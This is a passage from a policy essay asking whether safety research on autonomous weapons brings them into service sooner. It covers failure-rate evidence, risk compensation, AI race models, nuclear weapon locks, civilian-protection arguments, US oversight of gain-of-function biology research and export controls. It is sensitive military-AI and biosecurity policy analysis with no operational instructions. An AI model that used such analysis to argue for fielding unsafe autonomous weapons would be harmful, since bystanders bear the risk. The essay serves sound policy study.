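| Software that warns of nuclear attack | 1 in 10 million assessments | About 30 million |

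The X-62A made 27 AI-controlled intercepts in April 2026. Even if all of them had gone perfectly and were a fair sample of real conditions, they would rule out only a failure rate above roughly one in ten. That might satisfy the buyer of a cheap drone, but it would be almost no evidence that a jet is safe to fly beside people. Nobody will fly 300,000 test intercepts. Engineers can run that many in a simulator, but then they have to show that the simulator is accurate. Mathematical proof and run-time monitors therefore become more valuable as the permitted failure rate falls, because they can replace trials that would be too numerous to run.

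#### Cheap, expendable drones

An army under heavy jamming has reason to field even an unreliable autonomous drone. Suppose jamming stops 70 of every 100 piloted drones, and the other 30 reach their targets. Jamming doesn't affect the autonomous version, but its software fails half the time, so 50 of every 100 reach their targets. The army gains by fielding it immediately. A safety technique that raised the number to 60 would improve the drone, but the army would not field it any sooner. The technique would speed up fielding only if the autonomous drone had done worse than the piloted one without it.

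This assumes that a failed drone falls harmlessly into a field. If it sometimes attacked the soldiers who launched it, the army would want better evidence. The commander may care much less about errors that kill civilians on the enemy's side, so an army's tolerance for failure is a poor guide to how safe a weapon is for bystanders.

Russia's use of the V2U is direct evidence about this class of weapon, though it comes from one war and partly from Ukraine, Russia's enemy. The American case is less clear, because safety evidence could matter even for a cheap weapon if a force already owns the drones and lacks only approval. The more freely officials grant waivers, the less likely safety evidence is to matter.

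#### Aircraft that fly beside people

When an uncrewed jet fails near a crewed one, the air force may lose a pilot, so it has a reason to demand evidence of safety even if it cares only about winning. Kane and Chaudhry recall that in 2003 American Patriot air-defence batteries, working in a largely automatic mode, shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq, killing three aircrew. A later official inquiry found that operators had no way to question the sensor data when the system's assumptions stopped holding. The Patriot was a mature weapon that had been tested for decades, so even a long test record can leave a deadly fault undiscovered in this class of weapon.

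The X-62A provides test evidence for this class too. The claim that the new uncrewed combat jets will enter service later without better assurance is still an inference, because the date may depend on something other than the software, such as the budget or the production line.

#### Early warning and nuclear forces

In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged that the alarm was false. A machine that passed on one such false alarm in a million could still start a nuclear war, so commanders ought to demand more evidence before trusting a machine with this judgment than with any other.

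Governments would struggle to get assurance for software that detects nuclear attacks. Nobody has records of real nuclear missile attacks to test it on, and a barrier function can't distinguish a real missile from a false signal, just as it can't distinguish a lawful target from an unlawful one. Political commitments may also limit automation before missing assurance does. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. While governments hold to that, better assurance won't lead them to let a machine decide on a launch, but it could make commanders more willing to rely on software that sorts and ranks warnings before a person sees them. This argument rests on how serious a mistake would be, not on evidence that any government has held such software back because nobody could show it was safe.

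## Do safer autonomous weapons lead to less harm?

Safety research may bring some autonomous weapons into service earlier, though there is little evidence that it does. If it does, whether bystanders end up better or worse off depends largely on how often armed forces use the weapons and what they would have used instead.

### Uses, failures and harm

The unintended harm that a weapon does is

number of uses × failure rate × average harm per failure

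If an army uses a drone 1,000 times and 2% of uses go wrong, it has 20 failures. A safety technique that cuts the rate to 0.5% would reduce them to 5 if the army still used the drone 1,000 times. At 4,000 uses there would be 20 failures again, and at 10,000 there would be 50, so the technique reduces the number of failures only if use grows less than fourfold.

The harm per failure can change too. Suppose commanders used the old drone only in open country, where each failure killed two bystanders, but trust the new one enough to send it into towns, where each failure kills six. If they use the new drone 2,000 times, there are 10 failures, down from 20, but 60 deaths, up from 40.

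The extra attacks may also replace attacks by other weapons. Say the army goes from 1,000 drone attacks to 10,000, and that artillery goes wrong in 1% of attacks, with each error doing as much harm as a drone error. If all 9,000 extra drone attacks replace shelling, they prevent 90 artillery errors, and total errors fall from 110 to 50. If the army would not otherwise have made any of these attacks, errors rise from 20 to 50. Bystanders are better off if more than a third of the extra attacks (3,000) replace artillery. Any prediction that safer drones will reduce or increase deaths therefore depends on a guess about that proportion.

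The formula leaves out harm from attacks that work as intended. The old drone had 980 such attacks, and the new one, at 10,000 uses, has 9,950. If one in 50 of them kills a bystander whose death the commander foresaw and accepted, such deaths rise from about 20 to about 200. No failure caused these deaths, and the Pentagon's directive would not count them as unintended if the law and the rules of engagement allowed them. The formula also assumes that the war would happen anyway, but a government with better drones might be more willing to start one.

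### What drivers did with safer cars

Economists have argued for half a century over whether people offset safety improvements by taking more risks. American rules introduced in 1966 required seat belts and other safety devices in cars. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman compared actual road deaths with his estimate of how many people would have died without the rules, and concluded that "auto safety regulation has not affected the highway death rate" (quoted in the Fraser Institute's *Regulation*, 2023). He argued that drivers who felt protected drove less carefully, so there were more accidents but each did less harm.

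Peltzman has since called the study "a primitive piece of work" in an interview, *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up* (Peltzman and Strong). He says his critics accept that people respond in this way and dispute only how much. Most later estimates of the response are small. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) found some riskier driving, but the engineering benefits seemed to far outweigh it. *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (Cohen and Einav, 2003) found that seat belts saved fewer lives than the US road safety agency assumed, but found no significant evidence that belted drivers took more risks.

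*Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson, Liang and Sabia, 2022) extended that work to cover 1983 to 2019. Where police could stop drivers just for not wearing a belt, deaths among people in vehicles fell by 5% to 9%. If belted drivers had become more reckless, we would expect more pedestrians and cyclists to have died. The main estimates show no increase in those deaths, though a few alternative calculations do.

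This is good evidence that people don't automatically cancel out a safety improvement, but autonomous weapons differ from cars in two ways. Seat belts hardly change how many trips people make, whereas approving a weapon can take it from no uses to thousands. And a reckless driver risks their own life, while a commander who relies too much on a drone mostly risks other people's, including those of civilians near the target. A technique that stops a drone from hitting its own side protects its users but not those civilians, just as a seat belt protects a driver but not pedestrians.

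### When rivals compete

Armed forces also have rivals, and several researchers have modelled how competition affects caution. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model *n* teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so choosing more safety makes a team less likely to win. The winner's AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The teams' enmity, e, measures how much they mind losing. At 0 they don't care who wins, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

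If no team knows how capable any team is, including itself, each chooses

s = μ / (e × n)

or full safety if that comes to more than 1. With two teams, and with μ and e both equal to 1, s is 0.5, so half of all races end in disaster. With five teams, 80% do. If the two teams minded losing only half as much, they would take full precautions and the risk would vanish. If they could see each other's capabilities, however, it would rise to two-thirds.

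In this model, reducing how far safety precautions set a team back always helps. If a new technique halves that setback, the effect is the same as doubling μ, and the risk in the two-team race falls from a half to zero.

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) reach a less comforting result in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, because the states in their model can hold back. Two states race to be the first to use a new military technology successfully. Each has a level of knowledge, from 1 to 3, which rises by chance over time. In each round a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build or, once it has reached level 2, deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The powerful version gives a state a better chance of winning, but it carries a higher risk of a disaster that hurts both states, such as an accidental nuclear war. A state that reaches level 3 can use the technology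 without risk, which is a reason to wait. A disaster reduces each state's utility by 1, and losing the race reduces it by e, which is always less than 1.

The table shows what happens when both states are at level 2. It uses the values from one of the paper's examples, in which losing is 30% as bad as a disaster and the weaker version carries a 5% risk of disaster each time a state deploys it.

| Risk each time a state deploys the powerful version | Version that both states deploy | Chance that the race ends in disaster |
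|---|---|---|
| 22% | Weaker | About 9% |
| 16% | Powerful | About 17% |
| 6% | Powerful | About 6% |

When the powerful version carries a 22% risk, both states consider it too dangerous and choose the weaker one. If safety research cuts that risk to 16%, they switch to the powerful version, and the chance of disaster nearly doubles. The research would have to cut the risk to about 8% to make the two states as safe as they were at the start. Better safety technology therefore raises the total risk when it makes the powerful version safe enough for the states to choose, but doesn't reduce the danger enough to offset the added risk of switching.

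This can happen only if states were holding back in the first place. Stafford and colleagues assume that rivals settle on the safest outcome that neither has a reason to abandon. If the two states had already been deploying the powerful version at 22%, every improvement would have made them safer. States are more likely to have deployed it already if they greatly fear losing, so the model implies that safety research helps most between bitter enemies and is most likely to backfire between rivals who fear losing less. Russia seems not to be holding back, since it has already sent the V2U into combat. The United States would be holding back if its senior review is what keeps autonomous weapons out of service. The paper warns that partial advances may persuade governments that AI weapons are "safe enough to deploy, even if substantial risks remain".

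Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes a companion model by the same three researchers and two colleagues. In this model, too, competition can cancel the benefit of a safety breakthrough, because developers use the breakthrough to build more powerful systems. But the announcement says that a net increase in risk depends on restrictive assumptions and is "highly unlikely to apply in practice".

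In the companion model, developers trade safety for performance along a curve, while in *Safety Not Guaranteed* they choose between a few distinct versions, so a small improvement can make them switch. Approving a drone's autonomous mode is closer to a choice between versions, which makes the pessimistic result somewhat more relevant to weapons than the announcement suggests. However, neither model has been fitted to data on real weapons, and *Safety Not Guaranteed* assumes that a disaster always hurts the state that causes it. But a state that cares little about killing the other side's civilians by mistake isn't deterred by that risk, so reducing it won't change the state's decision.

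### Locks on nuclear weapons

In the early 1960s President John F. Kennedy and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, worried about the security of the nuclear weapons that the United States was sending to NATO forces in Europe, including allied troops. They stopped the shipments until plans to fit the weapons with safety locks were under way, according to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified American documents. The locks, called permissive action links, keep a warhead from going off until someone enters a secret code. Officials wanted to prevent an ally from seizing a weapon, or a "psychotic attempt to fire one".

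The Joint Chiefs of Staff argued that no single device could make the weapons both safer and readier for use. In the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), Kennedy nevertheless committed the government to buying locks for all the nuclear weapons "now dispersed and to be dispersed" to NATO commands.

The words "to be dispersed" show that Kennedy expected to send more weapons. A safety device had resolved his objection, so the halt could end, much as the enabling claim would predict. But the memorandum also covers weapons already in Europe, so the lack of locks had not kept them out. Kennedy stopped the shipments only until the locks were planned, not installed. NATO still had its reasons for wanting the weapons, and he might have resumed the shipments without locks if engineers had failed to design one.

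It is even harder to say whether the locks reduced the danger overall. They made each weapon less likely to be set off without authority, but they may have increased the number of weapons stationed abroad. Nobody has ever set off a nuclear weapon without authority, with or without a lock, so we can't tell from the record which effect was larger.

The locks also differ from most of the techniques that would help field an autonomous weapon. A permissive action link keeps the decision with a senior official, whereas a run-time monitor makes it easier to let a machine act by itself. Someone could therefore support permissive action links and consistently oppose run-time monitors.

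### Sharing safety technology with a rival

The United States had good reason to want locks on Soviet weapons too, since an unauthorised Soviet launch could have killed millions of Americans. American officials let the Soviet Union learn of the idea in the 1960s, but later administrations declined to give the locks to China or Pakistan. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who has studied such decisions, argues that they depend partly on how complex the technology is. Officials can pass on a simple idea in a speech, but sharing a complicated device requires the two countries' engineers to work closely together, and each side may fear that this work will reveal how its weapons operate.

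On that reasoning, a barrier function is easy to share, and researchers have already published the mathematics. Evidence that the filter works on a particular drone is much harder to share because it includes data on how the drone turns, what its sensors miss and how it responds to jamming. A rival might therefore get the technique without the tests that show when it fails.

Stafford and colleagues advise scientists and governments to consider risk compensation before sharing safety research on weapons. They suggest that it may sometimes be better to wait until the research can reduce the risk substantially, or to work on making a less powerful weapon safe, so that states choose it over a more dangerous one. But they also find that a state which has fallen behind a bitter enemy, and still has a chance of winning, may deploy its best weapon before it understands how the weapon behaves. Helping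 that state catch up can make both sides safer. They caution against applying this too generally, and say that reducing the hostility might work better.

In practice, it would be hard for an American official to decide whether to share a modest safety improvement with China. The official could not know whether the improvement would lead China to field a weapon sooner or only prevent an accident with one it was going to field anyway.

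### Would reliable weapons spare civilians?

Supporters of autonomous weapons argue that these weapons could kill fewer civilians than soldiers do, a case the roboticist Ronald Arkin has made for years. He argues that a robot doesn't have to protect its own life, so it can hold its fire until it has positively identified its target, and that it doesn't shoot out of fear or anger. The US government has made similar claims at the United Nations. Larry Lewis, who advised the State Department on civilian protection and served on the US delegation, writes in War on the Rocks' *AI Safety* that this was "a sincere position". Some of the delegates had helped draft an American order on reducing civilian casualties.

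Lewis and his colleagues at CNA, an American research organisation, have analysed the causes of more than 1,000 incidents of civilian harm. Lewis says AI could have helped in several ways, such as by recognising hospitals in images or watching a target area for changes that put more civilians at risk. A tool that watched the area could have alerted the crew if a bus had pulled up beside the target after they had checked it.

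This is the best evidence for the civilian-protection argument because it starts from real failures. But it identifies opportunities to prevent harm without measuring what happened when armed forces used the tools. Lewis complained that the Pentagon had done little to keep its promise to use AI in this way. The tools also don't require an autonomous weapon. A program that recognises hospitals can warn a pilot just as well as it can redirect a drone, so a government that mainly wanted to protect civilians could adopt it and leave the choice of target to people.

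Lewis points to precision-guided weapons as a precedent. The United States developed them to offset the Soviet Union's larger forces, then used the same technology to reduce civilian casualties. He adds that greater care in American operations increased the country's "freedom of action". Lewis sees this as an advantage, but critics worry that a government with more freedom to attack may attack more often.

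### Wars that cost fewer soldiers

Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, assume for the sake of argument that autonomous weapons will follow basic military ethics and kill no more civilians than conventional forces. They still expect the weapons to do harm, because a government that risks fewer of its own soldiers faces less political opposition at home to going to war. A strong country could more easily invade a weak one, and two strong countries might be readier to start a small conflict, which could then escalate.

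The researchers say that the effect gets worse as the weapons become more capable, even if they kill fewer civilians, so better engineering doesn't answer this objection. If autonomous weapons cut civilian deaths in the average war by 30%, an increase of about 43% in the number of wars would cancel the gain. The researchers also expect some countries without such weapons to turn to terrorism or assassination, because they couldn't deter an attacker by killing its soldiers. War crimes would be easier to hide with fewer people on the battlefield. The researchers would rather have autonomous weapons fight alongside soldiers than replace them, so that going to war still puts the attacker's own people at risk.

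The argument is plausible, but nobody knows how large the effect is. The paper relies on general research about military dominance and on the stated plans of armed forces, and it has no data on wars that autonomous weapons made more likely. Missiles and remotely piloted drones already let governments attack without risking many soldiers, so autonomy may add only a little to the existing temptation. Autonomy can also save the lives of soldiers defending their country from invasion, and a would-be invader may be less confident if the defender can keep fighting without running out of people.

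A careful state can also cause harm by prompting its rivals to rush. In *AI-Enabled Weapons and Just Preparation for War*, Davidovic and Regan argue that a state must test AI weapons rigorously before deploying them and must avoid frightening other states into deploying weapons they haven't tested properly. Suppose one country fields a well-tested drone that fails in 0.5% of uses, and its neighbour responds by rushing out one that fails in 5%. If each drone is used 1,000 times, the first country would expect 5 failures from its tests, but its decision would have led to 55. Davidovic and Regan recommend confidence-building measures between states and more careful language about preparing for war. Publishing a good testing method might also help, if the neighbour were willing to take the time to use it.

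### Human judgment

The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, has called since 2021 for a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects users can't adequately predict, and for a separate ban on using autonomous weapons against people. It would restrict other autonomous weapons, for example by limiting where and for how long they operate. Safety research could make a weapon's behaviour predictable enough to avoid the first ban. The second ban would still apply, because it rests partly on the view that a person should make the decision to kill another person.

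Supporters of the weapons reply that if a machine made half as many mistakes as the soldiers it replaced, banning it under such a rule would condemn some civilians to die for a principle they might not share. This is a serious reply, but they assume that a count of mistakes captures everything human judgment contributes. A soldier can see that a man with a rifle is trying to surrender, or that an order makes no sense now that the enemy has left the village.

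Davidovic and Regan describe a distinction that Heather Roff and David Danks draw between two kinds of trust. People trust a tool because it has behaved predictably, while they trust a comrade because they know that person's values and expect them to act decently in a situation new to both. Tests can establish the first kind of trust in a machine, but the second is much harder to establish. The more the machine learns and adapts in the field, the harder it becomes for the people beside it to know what it will prioritize.

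## What did oversight of dual-use biology research achieve?

Biologists have faced a version of this problem for decades, because research meant to protect people from a disease can also help someone spread it. The United States has tried to oversee such research for more than twenty years. From 2018 to mid-2025, its strictest case-by-case review covered only four projects. Three went ahead after changes, and one got no funding. Two blanket pauses interrupted dozens more projects. Nobody knows how many accidents or attacks this oversight prevented.

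### From advice to a funding ban

American oversight grew out of a 2004 report by a National Research Council committee chaired by the geneticist Gerald Fink. The Fink report addressed legitimate research that could reasonably produce knowledge or technology that others could use to cause harm. It had no legal force and relied mainly on scientists to check one another's plans. In 2007 a federal advisory board on biosecurity adopted the report's definition and identified seven kinds of experiment, as Grinbaum and Adomaitis recount in *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models* (2023). Officials call such work dual-use research of concern, or DURC.

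The board's hardest case came in 2011, after two teams altered the H5N1 bird-flu virus so that it could spread through the air between mammals. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, had funded both teams. The researchers said their work would help the world prepare for a pandemic, while critics said it could start one. The dispute brought the term "gain of function" into policy debates, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens*. The term refers to any genetic change that gives an organism a new or stronger ability.

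The board could only advise, so the authors and journals decided whether to publish. The board first asked them to leave out details that would let someone repeat the experiments. In 2012, after the authors revised their papers, it accepted publication. The Dutch government also made the Dutch team apply for an export licence.

By the time the board gave its advice, little was left to control. NIH had already paid for the experiments, the altered viruses existed and could escape, and editors and reviewers had read the papers. Later policies moved the decision to an earlier stage and added penalties.

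| Step | Who decides | When | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird-flu dispute, 2011–12 | Authors and journals, on the board's advice | After the experiments, before publication | None |
| DURC policies of 2012 and 2014 | Researchers and institutions flag projects, and funders approve plans to reduce the risk | Before and during the work | Loss of funding |
| Pause, 2014–17 | The federal government | Before and during the work | No funding while the pause lasts |
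| 2017 framework | The funder, on the advice of a health department group | Before funding | Refusal of funding, or extra conditions |
| 2024 policy | Institutions and funders, with a departmental review for the riskiest work | Before and during the work | Loss of funding |
| 2025 executive order | The president, acting through funders | At once, including work under way | Funding ended or suspended |
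| 2026 policy | The funder, on the advice of an independent body, but with some work banned outright | Before and during the work | Loss of funding, and up to five years without more |

The 2012 and 2014 policies used two lists. One named 15 agents and toxins, such as the Ebola virus, and the other named types of experiments, such as making an agent more harmful. A project came under review only if it matched both lists. Scientists could apply this test quickly, but it missed any experiment that made an unlisted virus more dangerous.

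In the summer of 2014, staff at one federal agency accidentally sent live anthrax bacteria to another laboratory, and researchers at a second agency found forgotten vials of smallpox virus in a cold room. That autumn the government stopped funding experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses spread more easily or cause worse disease. NIH identified 21 affected projects, according to GAO's 2023 audit of this oversight, *Public Health Preparedness*. In 2016 the advisory board concluded that only a small subset of gain-of-function research needed extra review.

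The health department set up that review in 2017. A funder such as NIH had to send a group of specialists in the department any proposal that the funder "reasonably anticipated" would create, transfer or use an enhanced pandemic pathogen. The group judged the proposal by eight criteria and advised the funder, which could ignore the advice.

In May 2024 the White House science office combined the DURC policies and the pathogen review into a single policy, due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May 2025 President Trump ordered the office to revise or replace it within 120 days (Congressional Research Service, *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*). The administration complained that earlier policies had "lacked adequate enforcement, transparency, and top-down oversight" (White House, *President Donald J. Trump Achieves Improved Safety and Security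 of Biological Research*, 2025). NIH then suspended work that might count as dangerous gain-of-function research. The replacement policy came more than ten months after the president's deadline.

It finally appeared in July 2026 as the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). It replaces the list of agents with an assessment of risk. The government will no longer fund research that has a substantial risk of producing one of seven outcomes, such as a more transmissible agent, and that could do serious harm to society. If a project could produce one of these outcomes, an independent body must check that it does not fall under the ban before a funder can support it.

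The policy relies heavily on scientists to report themselves. They must state in writing whether each proposal falls into either category, and their institution must certify the answer under penalty of law. The independent body may audit up to a quarter of the negative answers each year. If a funded project unexpectedly falls into one of the categories, the scientist must stop immediately and tell the funder within 24 hours. A laboratory can lose its grant and become ineligible for funding for up to five years, even if it honestly failed to recognise the problem.

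The government was supposed to set up the independent body by mid-October 2026 and issue detailed guidance by mid-November. It isn't clear whether the government met either deadline. The NIH said in *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* that projects it had paused in 2025 would stay paused until it had its own rules in place.

### What the reviews changed

Under the 2017 framework, NIH referred four projects, about one every two years. GAO's audit *High Risk Research* (2026) reports the outcome of each. Over roughly the same period, NIH supported 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year involving agents on the DURC list. Most were probably routine, since work on a listed agent needn't involve a listed experiment. Agencies tell other parts of the government, but not the public, how many they judged to be of concern.

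Four referrals could mean that very little research was dangerous enough to qualify, or that NIH overlooked projects it should have referred. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist and long-standing critic of the agency, told a Senate hearing in 2022 that NIH had failed "to identify and flag all covered projects", as NTD reported. The departmental group could review only what a funder sent it, so it could not catch any projects that NIH missed.

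GAO's 2023 audit shows how such a failure could happen without anyone acting in bad faith. The framework did not define "reasonably anticipated". One expert told the auditors that some readers might take the phrase to mean that a dangerous result was more likely than not, and others that it was certain. If a scientist put the chance at 30%, neither reading would require a referral, although a 30% chance of creating a pandemic virus is enormous. NIH officials told GAO that the criteria were clear enough, but the NIH institute that handled most of this research had told its staff, in its own written guidance, to refer doubtful cases.

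A third explanation is that scientists changed their plans to avoid the review. The institute let them choose between going through it, removing the risky part and submitting a new proposal. The departmental group was willing to accept one of the first three projects with extra precautions, but NIH funded it only after the researchers switched to methods that did not involve an enhanced pathogen. If other scientists made the same switch before anyone referred their proposals, the framework had more effect than the four cases suggest. The Congressional Research Service (2022) looked for public figures on how many proposals entered the review and were then withdrawn, and found none.

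The Pentagon's senior review of autonomous weapons presents the same puzzle, because outsiders can't see the cases that never reached it either.

The health department did not publish the names or qualifications of its biology reviewers, partly because staff had received threats over their supposed links to gain-of-function research. Without this information, GAO could not establish whether the group had the right expertise. In 2023 GAO asked the department to define the test for referring research for review and to publish more about how the group worked. By December 2025 the department had done neither. The new policy requires the independent body to name its members and publish a yearly report.

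The pauses affected far more research than the reviews did. In addition to the 21 projects paused in 2014, NIH paused 40 in 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese press report. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and doctors can treat it, so it is odd for it to dominate a list of pandemic threats. The 2025 pause also stopped some antibody research with no direct connection to pathogens, according to the same report. A pause takes effect quickly because officials don't have to examine each project first, but this also means it stops a lot of harmless work.

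There is much less evidence about research that scientists never proposed. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins, thinks the 2026 policy is meant "to put a chill on all kinds of research" on infectious disease. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) says that shutting down the broad categories of research in the policy would weaken the country's response to future outbreaks. Both are predictions, and microbiologists have an interest in protecting their own funding. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist, is harder to dismiss because he has campaigned for stricter controls. He says the policy could turn out anywhere "from too permissive to too restrictive", according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*.

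Experts also disagree about what society loses when such research stops. Of the eight GAO interviewed for its 2026 audit, four said that the riskiest gain-of-function research had helped produce vaccines or treatments, and four disagreed. In the literature they reviewed, the auditors found no outbreak identified as definitely coming from such research, although one of the eight experts believes beyond reasonable doubt that COVID-19 did. Anyone judging whether the oversight did more good than harm would have to guess at both the harm it prevented and the benefits it delayed.

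### How a medical purpose counts

Almost everyone who does this research says that it protects public health, and many of them are right, so a rule that exempted protective research would exempt nearly all of it. Researchers can also easily claim a protective purpose. When scientists published their reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus in 2005, they described their motive as "historical curiosity". Grinbaum and Adomaitis report that the scientists added a sentence about protecting people from future pandemics late in revising the paper.

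American policies have mostly treated a medical purpose as a benefit to weigh against the risk. Under the 2017 framework, reviewers had to decide whether the potential benefits to society justified the potential risks, and check that no equally effective but safer method could answer the same question. A team that wanted to enhance a dangerous virus to help design a vaccine would not have met the second requirement if it could learn just as much from a harmless relative.

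The framework made narrow exceptions for surveillance of natural viruses and for routine vaccine development and production, such as growing strains that multiply quickly. A reviewer could recognise these activities without judging anyone's motives. The 2026 policy says it does not prohibit the development of essential medical products. But it does not exempt research simply for being medical, and a footnote to its definition of banned research says officials should weigh potential medical benefit against potential harm.

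The 2026 policy treats national security in a similar way. An agency can request a decision within 30 days, instead of the usual 90, on research that is critical to national security, but only if the likely benefits exceed the risks. If officials applied the same approach to AI, a project described as "safety research" would still need review, but its promised safety benefits would count in its favour.

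### Proposals to extend the model to AI

Grinbaum and Adomaitis argue that research on powerful generative AI should count as DURC. They find a digital equivalent for each of the seven kinds of experiment that concerned the advisory board. Their equivalent of an experiment that makes a vaccine less effective is a language model that improves faster than the tools for detecting machine-written text. For experiments that help a germ spread, they suggest models that can disguise malicious code.

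The biological categories help a reviewer sort projects before they start, because most experiments on a virus don't make it resistant to a vaccine. The digital versions describe general abilities of language models, so almost any project to improve a model would qualify. Grinbaum and Adomaitis value the label partly for its symbolic and political effect, since they don't expect it to stop research. The label may well raise awareness, but it would do little to help a funder choose between two proposals.

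They also distinguish two meanings of "dual use": technology with both civilian and military applications, and research that is both very risky and very beneficial. They apply only the second to AI, but the first matters most for weapons, because safety research that helps field an autonomous weapon is mainly dual-use in that sense.

The US government has been more cautious about restricting research that exists only as software. The 2026 policy does not prohibit purely computational biology, including the use of software to design new organisms, unless it involves a foreign country, institution or person on an official list. The rules for dangerous research apply once someone proposes to make the organism. The White House science office is to convene a group to monitor developments where AI and biology meet, but according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls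 for monitoring AI dangers* (2026), the policy does not call for an outright ban on using AI in hazardous projects. So even in biology, where the feared result is a pandemic, officials chose to control the physical step. For an autonomous weapon, the equivalent step would be building or fielding it, which would come long after the mathematics was published.

### Where the comparison fails

Oversight bodies review biology research before it begins mainly to guard against accidents, such as a virus escaping from a laboratory, and misuse by outsiders. The first reason does not apply to testing a barrier function in simulation, because a failure there hurts nobody.

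The other reason, misuse, applies very differently when the user is a lawful government. Suppose a university asks the Pentagon to fund a better geofence for small drones, and a panel reviews the proposal as it would a biology project. Critics worry that the US armed forces will put the geofence in an autonomous weapon. But DURC policies define misuse as a threat to public health, safety or national security, and the Pentagon would say that a more reliable American weapon improves national security. The panel would therefore record the outcome the critics fear as a benefit, and would count only use by an enemy or a criminal as a risk.

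The Pentagon would also be judging research whose results it wants to use. GAO says good oversight requires a reviewer "structurally distinct and separate" from the organisations under review. Biology oversight has had a similar problem, because the 2017 framework relied on NIH to refer projects that NIH was considering funding. But the Pentagon would want to use the geofence itself, while NIH does not plan to use an enhanced virus. A panel with members from outside the department might give more weight to civilians if it had the authority to consider lawful military use as a possible harm, which none of the biology policies would give it.

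The list of agents has no obvious counterpart either. It has only fifteen agents and toxins, and most biologists never work with any of them. A list of sensitive control methods would have to include barrier functions, shields and training with a limit on average cost, which civilian engineers use for cars, satellites and delivery robots. The 2026 approach of asking about outcomes doesn't solve this problem. If the outcome of concern were "makes an autonomous machine more reliable", the definition would cover the whole field.

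A narrower list could name applications, such as choosing targets or planning air strikes. Officials could apply it more easily, and it would leave most civilian research alone. It would cover the strike planner that Bagci and colleagues built but not the published training methods behind it, and the enabling claim depends on such general techniques.

Biology also has physical bottlenecks. American laboratories that hold the most dangerous agents must generally register with the government, which inspects them. Someone who reads a paper about an altered virus still needs the virus, the equipment and the skill to handle it, whereas an engineer can try a published barrier function on a laptop the same afternoon. Using the function in a weapon also takes test data on a particular drone, but an army that wants autonomous weapons probably has those data already.

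The amount of research would also be a problem. The departmental group handled four projects in more than seven years, and the new body has up to 90 days for each review. Papers and projects aren't the same thing, but a panel that examined even a tenth of the 200-odd papers on run-time assurance from 2020 to 2023 would be far busier than the departmental group was.

Oversight through grants would also miss research that companies pay for themselves. The 2026 policy requires institutions that receive federal money for life sciences to report their privately funded gain-of-function work, but it only encourages laboratories without such money to follow similar rules. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* says it is difficult to know how much private research the federal rules would cover if they were extended. The gap would probably be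 wider in AI, where companies do much of the leading research with their own money.

One part of the biology review, asking whether a safer method would do, seems easier to copy. A funder could ask a team to demonstrate its geofence on a delivery drone instead of a strike aircraft, much as NIH waited for influenza researchers to find another method. This would keep data about the strike aircraft out of the published paper. But replacing a dangerous virus with a harmless one removes most of the danger, because the danger is in the virus. Switching aircraft would remove less, because a team that gets a geofence working on a delivery drone has done most of the work needed to use it on a weapon.

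## How do export controls treat published research?

American export controls mostly exempt published research. They apply to unpublished details, private help for foreigners and equipment. Anyone in the world may read a paper on keeping a drone inside a geofence, but an American engineer needs a licence to help a foreign air force build the method into its armed drones. Export officials mostly consider who will receive something and what they will do with it, whereas biology reviewers try to judge what an experiment might lead to. The export officials' approach is closer to the concern about autonomous weapons, at least when the weapons belong to another country.

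### Two sets of rules

The United States has two export control systems. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls dual-use items, meaning those with both civilian and military uses, and some less sensitive military parts. The State Department controls munitions, including armed drones. Its rules are stricter, and exporters often need a licence even to supply a friendly country.

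Both systems control information as well as objects. Under the Commerce rules, "technology" means, roughly, the information necessary to develop, make or use a controlled item. The State Department's equivalent is "technical data", the information required to design, build, operate, repair or modify a weapon or other defence article. *Technical data*, in the government's online collection of regulations (eCFR), excludes "general scientific, mathematical, or engineering principles commonly taught in schools, colleges, and universities". The formula for a vehicle's stopping distance therefore isn't technical data, but the measured braking rate of a particular army vehicle on a wet road may be, if the army hasn't published it.

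A person can export information without sending it abroad. If an engineer in Ohio explains a controlled design to a colleague who is an Indian citizen, American law treats the conversation as an export to India, because the colleague could take the knowledge home. Officials call this a "deemed export". According to BIS's *Deemed Exports*, universities and research institutes are among the usual applicants for deemed export licences. The rule does not cover permanent residents or people with protected status in the United States.

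John Reece Roth, a plasma physicist at the University of Tennessee, went to prison for breaking the munitions version of this rule. He was working under a US Air Force contract on plasma devices for steering drones, and he gave a Chinese and an Iranian graduate student access to controlled data. A jury convicted him in 2008, and a judge sentenced him to four years.

### Why published work is exempt

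In the early 1980s, American officials feared that the Soviet Union was collecting military technology from American campuses and conferences. A National Academy of Sciences panel led by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, examined the problem in *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982). The panel found that a great deal of technology was reaching the Soviet Union, but very little of it came from universities and open science. It recommended leaving nearly all university research unrestricted.

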